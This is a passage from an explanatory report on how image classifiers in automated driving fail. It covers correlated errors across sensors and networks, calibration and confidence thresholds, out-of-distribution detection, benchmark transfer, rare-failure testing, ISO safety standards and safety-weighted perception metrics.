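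These results match what Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, and one would expect the same of image classifiers. A vote removes errors peculiar to one bad network but keeps those that most of the networks share. The comparison is limited, because a programmer misreading a specification differs from a network being misled by a photograph's background, and Ron and colleagues tested only one small programming problem.

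### Camera, radar and lidar

Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer failures than two networks that analyse the same camera image. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes this argument in detail. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, though unrelated metal objects can mislead radar. In fog or heavy rain, a camera may miss an object, while lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may report one that isn't there because the pulses bounce off drops in the air.

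The paper relies on this argument because testing the complete system directly would take the equivalent of recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If the sensors' errors are nearly independent, developers can test each sensor on much less data and multiply the error rates. This assumption is weaker than full independence because joint errors can exceed the product of the separate rates by a constant factor, but it is still demanding. If two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000, the correlation between their misses must be no more than about 0.004 to keep joint misses within five times the independent rate.

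*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) warns against assuming that errors are independent. In its preliminary experiments, neural networks made correlated errors even when they received data from different sources. The paper says these findings don't carry over directly to sensors as different as a camera, lidar and radar, and suggests training networks so that their failures are less correlated.

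Different sensors can also fail together because they rely on shared software or calibration after the measurement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes software faults that can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. It also describes calibration faults, in which the system has the wrong orientation for a sensor, so the sensor's reported positions are shifted although it appears healthy. Giving more weight to whichever sensor looks reliable does not correct either kind of fault.

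The rule that combines the sensors can discard a correct reading. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) examined Openpilot, a driver-assistance program that uses a camera and radar. In one collision, the radar correctly located the car ahead, but Openpilot gave priority to the camera and ignored any vehicle ahead if the camera's confidence was below 50%. Using the radar data would have prevented the crash. In another collision, the camera's wrong estimate happened to match the radar reading of a vehicle in the next lane, so Openpilot chose that reading over a nearly correct one.

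The researchers deliberately searched for such collisions, so their cases don't indicate how often the problem occurs. They do show that a second sensor provides no protection when the system lets the first one override it. The argument from physics may still be right about the sensors themselves. To estimate ρ for a whole car, testers would have to count the objects the combined system missed and check which sensors had detected them.

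### What a confidence threshold removes

With a confidence threshold, the software accepts a label only if the classifier's confidence in it exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.9. Otherwise it treats the object as unknown. A higher threshold removes more errors but also rejects more correct labels. To compare classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues sort the images by confidence and plot the accuracy on the 10% with the highest confidence, then the top 20%, and so on. If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, accuracy is high among the most confident labels and falls as the plot includes less confident ones.

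Thresholds work best on errors in which two labels are nearly tied. Two nearly equal top scores can't be much above 0.5 each, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects them. These errors also tend to change in the next frame. Repeated looks and thresholds therefore correct some of the same errors, and an engineer who multiplied their benefits would overestimate the protection. The overlap is not complete, since Shankar and colleagues show examples in which a network's confidence changed greatly between nearly identical frames.

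A threshold of 0.9 is easier to interpret if the classifier is calibrated, because at least 90% of the accepted labels should then be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that many networks of the time were overconfident. It recommended dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of labelled images. In the earlier example with logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "stop sign" from 0.90 to 0.68. The order of the labels stays the same, so this method doesn't correct any wrong labels. Some later networks are well calibrated on ImageNet without it.

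A confidence threshold can fail on some slices of the data even when the classifier is calibrated on average. Classifier B in the snow example gave every label a confidence of 0.98 and was perfectly calibrated on average, but a threshold of 0.9 would reject none of its errors on snowy stop signs.

A calibrated classifier can be wrong on every image in a slice. If it gives every label a confidence of c, a share 1 − c of its labels must be wrong, and all of these errors can fall in slices where it always fails. With a confidence of 0.99, this share is 1%, which is also the share of objects that the classifier in the ten-frame calculation always misses. It could label such an object wrongly in all ten frames, each time with a confidence of 0.99, and still be calibrated.

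Choosing a better temperature wouldn't help, because the same temperature applies to every image and lowers confidence both inside and outside the slice. Developers would have to identify the slice first and then measure calibration within it.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. If snowy signs rise to 10% of the images, classifier B is right only 92% of the time, but its confidence stays at 0.98. A developer who calibrated it on the old mix of images would not know unless someone labelled new images from the road.

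### Objects that are not on the list

If an object belongs to none of the classifier's categories, every label is wrong, and a confidence threshold helps only if the classifier's confidence is low. Researchers call the task of recognising such images out-of-distribution detection. Networks usually give lower confidence to unfamiliar objects than to familiar ones. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, confidence alone remained competitive with more elaborate methods on the usual test collections. But these collections often combined photographs of objects with very different pictures, such as textures, scenes or random noise, which are easier to tell apart.

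ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, was designed as a harder test. Its 2,000 photographs come from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection from the same source, and show objects outside the 1,000 kinds on ImageNet's usual list. A photograph qualified if a ResNet-50 gave it one of the usual labels with high confidence, and clear ones were then selected by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not on the list, although *Triceratops* is.

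To score a network, Hendrycks and colleagues mixed these unfamiliar photographs with ordinary ImageNet photographs of 200 listed kinds of object. They ranked all the photographs from lowest to highest confidence and moved a cut-off down the ranking. At each point, they measured precision, the share of photographs above the cut-off that were unfamiliar. The score is the average precision over all levels of recall, the share of unfamiliar photographs found so far. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores 16.67% because one photograph in six is unfamiliar.

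ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly worse than a random ranking, because the researchers had chosen photographs that it classified with high confidence. But networks with other designs scored about the same, with 16.1% for DenseNet-121 and 16.6% for VGG-16. Their confidence was also useless for picking out these photographs, so the different designs shared the overconfidence. Like the scores on ImageNet-A, these figures apply only to a deliberately difficult selection.

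Other ways of detecting unfamiliar objects did not solve the problem. Using the largest logit instead of the confidence changed the score by a few tenths of a point. Training an additional part of the network to estimate its own reliability lowered the score to 14.3%. Larger and newer networks did better, and DeiT-base reached 24.8%, the highest score in the study. However, from ResNet-50 to DeiT-base, the score on ImageNet-O rose by less than 9 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 26.

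These results cover networks up to 2021, so they don't establish how well the detectors of 2026 perform. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes a trivial test for networks trained on ImageNet-22K, which contains these objects under their correct names. The billions of captioned pictures used to train newer encoders probably include most of them too. A high score would then show that the encoder can recognize a *Tyrannosaurus*, but not that it would detect an object missing from its training data.

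A detector that does well in such a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use, where unfamiliar objects may be far rarer than one in six. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones, and 1 object in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 objects, it will flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 5,000 familiar ones. Only about 2% of its warnings will be correct, so a car that braked for each warning would brake about 50 times for every unfamiliar object it detected.

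## How well benchmark results predict error rates on other data

Whether most of a detector's warnings are correct depends on how common unfamiliar objects are, and a classifier's error rate depends on frequencies in the same way. If slices don't overlap and together cover all inputs,

error rate in use = sum over all slices of (share of inputs in the slice × error rate in the slice)

This is Pai's formula with the inputs sorted into groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, whose proportions can differ between training and use.

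A curated collection can at best estimate the error rate in a slice, and the total error rate also depends on how common that slice is. Suppose a classifier mislabels 98% of the images in one slice, as DenseNet-121 does on ImageNet-A, and 1% of all other images. If the slice makes up 1 in 100 inputs, the total error rate is 1.97%, and the slice causes about half of the errors. If it makes up 1 in 100,000, it adds only about 0.001 percentage points. Even that can matter in a large fleet, because 10,000 cars that each classify 1,000 objects a day would mislabel about 98 objects from the slice every day.

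ImageNet-A can't be used to estimate the missing frequency. The dragonfly count gives a rough estimate, but only for one kind of object in photographs from a wildlife site.

A change in how often each kind of case occurs tends to raise the error rate. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains, training lowers the average error rate by reducing errors on common cases while allowing more on rare ones. The error rate therefore rises when rare cases become common, for example when a rural hospital uses a system trained on a university hospital's patients. Koh and colleagues report that a network that identifies land use in satellite images is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. Its overall accuracy would be 53% with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and 35% with the proportions reversed.

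### ImageNet collected a second time

A developer might want a benchmark to predict which of two classifiers will do better on new data, how often each will be wrong, or which images each will get wrong. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the first two predictions under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test photographs, downloading new photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period and having Mechanical Turk workers pick out those that matched each label. They then ran existing networks on 10,000 of the new photographs.

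All the networks were less accurate on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The random choice of 10,000 photographs explains about one point of the drop at most. The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, for example, came 64th on both sets. But networks that were nearly tied changed places, and the network that had ranked fourth, 0.4 points behind the leader, came first on the new photographs.

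The original scores predicted the ranking well but not the error rate. ResNet-152 made about one and a half times as many errors as its original score implied. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, the best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Newer networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than older ones did. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test photographs went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Researchers had tuned their networks on the original photographs for years, which could have inflated those scores. But if tuning were the main cause of the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, because their developers had the most opportunity to tune them. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could still have caused a similar loss in every network.

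They think the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. To test how much the choice of photographs matters, they built three versions of the new set from the same candidates. The versions differed in the average share of workers who had selected each photograph for its label.

| Average share of workers who selected a photograph | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
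| 93% | +2.1 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 73% | −11.8 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. An error rate on "photographs of ImageNet's objects" therefore means little without a description of how the photographs were chosen.

The original photographs had an average vote share of 71%, so the hardest version should have been about as easy as the original. Classifiers' lower scores on it may come partly from chance in the voting, since sometimes only ten workers judged a photograph. If the new candidates were less clear on average than ImageNet's photographs, some of those chosen would have owed their vote share to lucky votes and would be harder than that share suggests.

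### Accuracies on a straight line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined in *Accuracy on the Line* whether the regular pattern in these results also holds for other kinds of data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on images like its training images against its accuracy on a different collection.

The points lie closest to a straight line on what statisticians call the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues show how a line could arise on this scale. Assume that each image has a difficulty and each model a skill, and that the chance of a correct label depends only on the difference. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,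 then

probit of accuracy = (skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

If a new collection has the same σ but a larger μ, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The ImageNet results fit this well. Subtracting 0.33 from each model's original accuracy on the probit scale predicts new accuracies of 67.4% for ResNet-152 and 43.4% for AlexNet, both within one percentage point of the measured accuracies.

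Miller and colleagues measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line accounts for. The table shows some of their results.

| Training data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of the same ten categories | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The photographs collected by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 |
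| Wildlife photographs, after pre-training on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

A value near 1 means the models keep their ranking, but their accuracy may still change. To draw the line, a tester needs some labelled images from the new collection. After testing a few models on these images, the tester can predict other models' accuracy on the new collection from their original scores.

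The relation did not hold for networks that detect tumours in tissue slides. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital, where guessing would give 50%. Large differences remained even when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently, and testing on slides from familiar hospitals evidently doesn't measure how much a network depends on those details.

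In a simple mathematical model, Miller and colleagues show that a linear trend appears if the change in the data is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. The trend can disappear if someone uses knowledge of the classifiers to choose the change. The filter for ImageNet-A had this effect, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 differ by about 20 points on ImageNet but score about the same on ImageNet-A. Earlier research had found a linear trend on ObjectNet, whose designers didn't filter photographs in this way.

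### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets from applications in which the data change, for example because wildlife researchers install new cameras. Models trained in the ordinary way were substantially less accurate on the changed data in all ten. But the team only included datasets with a large drop in accuracy, so this result doesn't show how often changes in the data reduce accuracy. They left out several candidates because accuracy hardly fell, including one for recognising objects in images taken from cars in different places.

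Developers usually retrain an ImageNet network for their own task, so it matters whether a better ImageNet network also becomes a better network for the new task. To test this, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt retrained 19 network designs on six image collections that experts had assembled for practical purposes (*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, 2023). The table covers the designs with an ImageNet accuracy above 70%. Its last column shows how many points each task's usual score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises along a trend line for 10 more points on ImageNet.

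| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

These correlations are far weaker than the fits of Miller and colleagues. One reason is the narrow range of ImageNet accuracy, 70% to 83%, within which small differences in training can hide a trend. When Fang and colleagues included AlexNet and other old designs, the trends looked strong. ImageNet accuracy therefore helped predict performance on these tasks when networks differed widely, but it was of little use for comparing modern networks a few points apart.

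For eye disease, at least, networks stopped improving before they reached the best possible score. Fang and colleagues raised the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.03 just by varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures more. With larger pictures and extra data as well, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890, while the winners of a public competition had reached 0.936.

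Earlier research found that as networks improved on ImageNet, they also improved steadily on 12 other datasets, all taken from the web, like ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy predicts results on web photographs better than it predicts results on microscope or satellite images. The networks they tested date from 2022 or earlier, so the exact gains may not hold for newer encoders.

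### When a better score goes with worse results

Spurious cues should break the relation between scores on old and new data, because relying on a cue helps only where it still predicts the label. Suppose one network recognises cows by their shape and is 85% accurate everywhere, while another uses the green background and is 95% accurate on the original photographs. The second network will still be more accurate on a new collection if the background identifies 90% of cows there, but less accurate than the first if it identifies only 60%.

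A straight line with a positive slope therefore doesn't show that networks ignore spurious cues, because the cues may still work in the new collection. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is true of most of the standard collections for testing reliance on such cues. They derive conditions under which a collection does reveal the reliance, and show that the strong positive relation then disappears. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this research, recommends that researchers prefer collections without this relation. Such collections are better for diagnosing a weakness, but they don't necessarily resemble the data in use.

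In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label. They gave training images wrong labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, the usual relation reversed, and higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. The relation was positive when the labels were correct, despite the spurious correlation, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fully memorise the wrong labels.

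A network can memorise a wrong label only by using details that are irrelevant to the object. Suppose the object's real features add 1 to the score for the correct label, and the network also gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 100 irrelevant measurements. On familiar images, these measurements are randomly +1 or −1, so they mostly cancel and typically change the score by only about 0.2 in total. If a new camera shifts all of them by 1 in the harmful direction, they lower the score by 2, and the network gets nearly every image wrong. In the simulations of Sanyal and colleagues, more training data made this problem worse when some labels were wrong, because the network had more wrong labels to memorise.

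Having half the labels wrong is extreme, so this experiment shows that a reversal can happen but not that it is common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals in standard collections instead. An average over a whole collection can hide a reversal in part of it. For example, if a new collection has 80% daylight photographs and 20% night photographs, and network A is right on 80% of the daylight ones and 60% of the night ones, it is right on 76% overall. If network B is right on 92% and 50%, it is right on about 84% overall, so it is better on average even though it is worse at night.

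Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such subsets without knowing what to look for. They trained hundreds or thousands of networks for each collection and recorded which new images each one classified correctly. They then used software to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the total. The photographs in this subset showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the rest tended to show centred animals in daylight. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total.

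A search through so many subsets could produce a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the subset with one group of networks and measuring the correlation with another. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result either. But the researchers used the same images for the search and the final test, so a developer would still have to describe the subset and check it on new images. The X-ray subset could be hard to describe, because the largest difference they highlight is that one group of lung conditions appears in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set.

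A correlation also doesn't show how large an effect is. With a correlation of −0.60, the networks with better benchmark results could be much worse on those X-rays or only a fraction of a point worse. On a collection of drawings and photographs, the search found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the new images.

These results rule out using an average to predict particular failures. The straight line relates only averages, so two networks at the same point on it can fail on quite different images, like classifiers A and B in the snow example. The evidence supports predicting the ranking of clearly different networks on similar data, but testers can predict average error rates only after measuring the drop for some networks on the new data.

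### Estimating an error rate without labels

A car records far more images than people can label. Its developers could estimate the classifier's accuracy on unlabeled images from its average confidence, but this fails when that confidence stays high in unfamiliar conditions, as classifier B's did when snowy signs became more common.

Another approach estimates the error rate from how often networks disagree. Suppose many training runs of one design form a calibrated ensemble, meaning, for example, that of the pictures that 80% of the runs label "stop sign", 80% are stop signs. If there are only two possible labels, two randomly chosen runs disagree on these pictures with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A single run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate, and it can be measured without knowing the correct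 labels.

Calibration can fail on new data, so *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a different relation. When the accuracies of many networks on old and new data lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A tester can therefore fit the agreement line from unlabelled images and use it in place of the accuracy line. Suppose pairs of networks agree on 85% of the old images and 75% of the new ones, and the line has a slope of 1. Agreement has fallen by 0.36 on the probit scale. Lowering an old accuracy of 80% by the same amount gives an estimate of 68% on the new images.

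This method can give a wrong estimate when the networks share errors. If all the networks give a snowy stop sign the same wrong label, they agree, so a rise in the number of snowy signs lowers their accuracy but not their agreement. The estimate is also an average, so it could be right for a whole collection and still conceal low accuracy on a subset like the infrared photographs.

Developers can try to find such subsets automatically, but errors in the grouping carry over into the estimate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared networks by their average accuracy over groups with and without a spurious cue. On Follicles, a difficult dataset, networks with similar validation scores had noticeably different test scores even when the groups were correct, though the network with the best validation score also had the best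 test score. When SpRAy, an automatic method, supplied the groups, choosing a network by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. SpRAy may have detected a different cue from the intended one.

A small random sample of labelled images from actual use can be used to estimate a classifier's error rate without most of the assumptions needed to predict it from a benchmark. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of its inputs, 1,000 such images will usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, whatever causes the errors. This is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not to measure failures that occur once in a million inputs.

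### Failures too rare to observe

When failures are rare, testers may see none. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.03%.

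*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The calculation covers deaths from any cause, and a far shorter test could measure how often a classifier gives a wrong label. Actual crash rates come from the records of deployed cars.

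Safety assessment relies heavily on testing because mathematical proofs of correct behaviour don't yet scale to large networks, as the National Academies note. After n trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, but this assumes that the trials are independent and come from the deployment distribution. When errors are systematic, violating either assumption can make the limit much too low. Ten thousand video frames that show only 500 different objects may contain little more information than 500 trials. The limit would then be closer to 0.6% than to 0.03%.

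Weather has a similar effect on test mileage. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day for 275 days, and its classifier fails only in weather that occurs on 1 day in 300. On those days, the cars cause one death per 100,000 miles. The long-run average is about 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the human rate. If the deaths were spread independently over all miles, the fleet would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the test without one. Because they all occur in the same weather, the chance is 40%, the probability that the test includes no such day.

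If the fleet tests only where this weather never occurs, no number of miles will reveal the problem, and the limit applies to the test conditions, not to the places where customers will drive. Retraining the classifier can also introduce errors that the old version didn't make, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

Testers who already suspect that a classifier does poorly on a particular slice of inputs can test that slice with far fewer images. Suppose the slice makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs, and the classifier correctly labels all 300 independent images that testers collect from it. The error rate in the slice is then below 1% with 95% confidence, so the slice contributes less than 1 error per 10 million inputs. Establishing the same limit for all inputs would take about 30 million random inputs without an error. This approach depends on testers thinking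 of the slice, estimating its frequency well, and collecting images that represent it as it occurs in use.

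## When a wrong label becomes a hazard

A hazard is a condition of the whole system, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian. A wrong label leads to a hazard only if the rest of the system fails to compensate for the error, and whether anyone then gets hurt depends on the traffic. So even a well-measured error rate for a slice of the data doesn't show how often those errors do harm.

### From the scene to the collision

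ISO 21448 covers cars whose parts all work as designed but whose performance falls short. It describes how a triggering condition in the scene, such as snow on a sign, exposes a weakness in a component (a functional insufficiency). The component then produces a wrong output (an output insufficiency), which may make the car behave hazardously. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sign that requires drivers to stop but looks unlike any sign in the network's training data. If the network mislabels it, the car may drive on, but the error is harmless if the wrong label belongs to another sign that also means "stop".

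A snow-covered stop sign can illustrate the whole chain. Suppose that snow covers 1 in 1,000 of the stop signs a car approaches, and that the classifier labels 80% of these "billboard" in every frame. The car may still stop because its map shows the sign or because the car ahead stops, so assume that it drives on in half of these cases. Assume also that another vehicle is crossing 1 time in 50. The probability of a dangerous encounter per stop sign is then

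0.001 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or 1 in 125,000. The classifier's error rate is only one of the four factors, and halving any of them halves the risk. But engineers have to measure all four in snow. Snow may hide the lane markings that help the car place itself on its map, and it may keep other drivers at home. Someone who took the last two factors from dry weather could get the risk badly wrong in either direction.

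The standard described in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers are supposed to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. When testers discover that a classifier fails on snowy signs, they move a scenario from the unknown group to the known one. They can do this only for errors with a cause people can describe. If a pattern too faint to see triggers the error, engineers can at best measure how often such errors occur under broad conditions, such as rain at night.

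### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, supplements ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262. According to the scope reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, it covers dangerous vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". The three terms appear to follow the older standards. A network that labels a snowy stop sign "billboard" because it learned from too few such signs has an output insufficiency. A programming mistake that swaps the red and blue values before the picture reaches the network is a systematic error. A stray particle that flips a bit in the chip causes a random hardware error.

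If this reading is right, output insufficiencies include both weak slices and labels that flicker because two logits are nearly tied. Machine-learning researchers call a weak slice a systematic failure, but on this reading it does not belong under "systematic errors".

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes what developers must do under the specification. They must derive safety requirements for the AI component and link each one to requirements for the data. They must then test the component both alone and in the larger system, monitor it after release, and reapprove every modified version.

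Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The triggering condition is a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car may then compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit something. Because the driver remains responsible, ISO 26262 puts this risk in its lowest class, which has no special safety requirements. ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the risk for the same severity and controllability ratings.

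For the software that recognises whether the car is on a suitable road, Abbaspour and colleagues propose at least 99% correct answers and at most one false classification in ten hours. The software answers at least five times a second, which is at least 180,000 times in ten hours, so 99% accuracy permits at least 1,800 wrong answers. If a "false classification" is one wrong answer, the second limit is at least 1,800 times as strict as the first. If it is an unbroken run of wrong answers, one error lasting six minutes would satisfy both limits. In that case, the requirements would also need to limit how long an error may last.

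They also require that accuracy differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between dry and wet roads. These categories are broad, so a failure on the few roads that run beside a motorway would hardly change the average accuracy for any of them.

One example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours. A system that makes one false classification every 1,000 kilometres would meet the target only if no more than 1 in 1,000 false classifications led to an undesired event. The developers would have to demonstrate this separately, because tests of the classifier don't measure how often its errors lead to such events.

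### The same number of errors with different risks

Safety engineers often calculate risk by multiplying how often something happens (exposure) by how bad it is (severity). Accuracy includes only how often errors happen. Suppose two systems each make 100 errors on 10,000 objects, so both are 99% accurate. One confuses buses with trucks, which seldom changes how the car brakes, while the other overlooks pedestrians in the road.

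Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, leave labels out of their safety requirement, arguing that a car should avoid hitting objects of any class. This makes sense for a solid object in the car's lane. But a label also helps the car predict what an object will do, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road and a post will not. With signs and traffic lights, the car needs the right label to follow the instruction. A wrong label is therefore most likely to matter when the object could move into the car's path or gives an instruction.

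The duration of an error also matters. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in ten frames at 10 frames a second. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road 30 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as it detects him. It then needs about 12 metres to stop, not counting delays in the software and the brakes.

| Frames missed in a row | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
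|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 m | Stops 18 m before the pedestrian |
| 10 | 16.1 m | Stops 4 m before him |
| 12 | 13.3 m | Stops about 1 m before him |
| 14 | 10.6 m | Hits him at about 18 km/h |
| 16 | 7.8 m | Hits him at about 30 km/h |
| 20 | 2.2 m | Hits him at about 45 km/h |

In this example, the first twelve misses have no consequences, and how badly the pedestrian is hurt depends on the next few. At the same error rate per frame, twenty misses in a row on one pedestrian could kill him, whereas one miss on each of twenty pedestrians would cause no collision.

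The software that processes the detector's output can shorten or lengthen a run of errors. A tracker, which connects detections of the same object across frames, can keep an object in memory while the detector misses it. But trackers may wait before they report a new object, to avoid reacting to false alarms. If a tracker required four detections in a row and restarted its count after every miss, it would never report an object that the detector missed in every fourth frame, so these scattered misses would be as dangerous as an unbroken run.

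### Measures that weigh errors by their effect on driving

Researchers have proposed many ways to give dangerous errors more weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises undetected objects in the zones around a car where a collision is possible. In one of its comparisons, the result with the highest mean average precision of the four, 0.37, had a safety score of 0.47, while another with a mean average precision of only 0.22 had a safety score of 0.58. *EPSM* (2025) combines the detection of objects and lanes in a single safety score. Both papers warn that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

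Liao and colleagues require that a detector's box cover the whole object as seen from the car and be no farther away than the object. Suppose a truck is 20 metres ahead, and one detector places it at 18 metres and another at 22. Both are wrong by 2 metres, so they count equally toward average position error. Only the 22-metre estimate is unsafe under the requirement, because the car may brake too late. A detector could meet the requirement by placing every object directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move. Liao and colleagues therefore use their measure together with ordinary accuracy.

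*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error. Developers can use the estimate early because it does not require a complete driving system. The estimate does not include corrections the car could make later by replanning.

Planner-centric measures do include the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the best-known one. It runs the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compares the two sets of probabilities that the planner gives to the car's future positions. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

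divergence = sum over all positions of p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability the planner gives an action when its input is the true objects, and q is the probability when its input is the detected ones. To simplify, suppose the planner can only brake or drive on, and gives braking a probability of 0.9 when its input includes a pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability falls to 0.2, the divergence is about 1.15. If the detector mistakes a bus for a truck and the probability changes from 0.9 to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. People without special training agreed with this measure significantly more often than with earlier ones, but this doesn't show that it predicts collisions.

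The result also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that another planner may react differently to the same error, so scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same planner. Developers who replace the planner have to repeat the evaluation even if the detector stays the same.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner to find where a missed object would matter. The method inserts an imaginary object at many places around the car and records where the object would change the planner's action. A simple braking system calculates how hard to brake for each object and applies the strongest braking. Missing a car in a distant lane then doesn't change the braking, and neither does missing any object when the car is already braking as hard as it can.

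Their method also accounts for errors that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Suppose two pedestrians each require hard braking. If the detector misses only one, the car still brakes for the other, but if it misses both, the car drives on. A measure that considers one error at a time would rate each miss as harmless. This weakness matters most for systematic errors, because misses with the same cause, such as fog, are likely to coincide.

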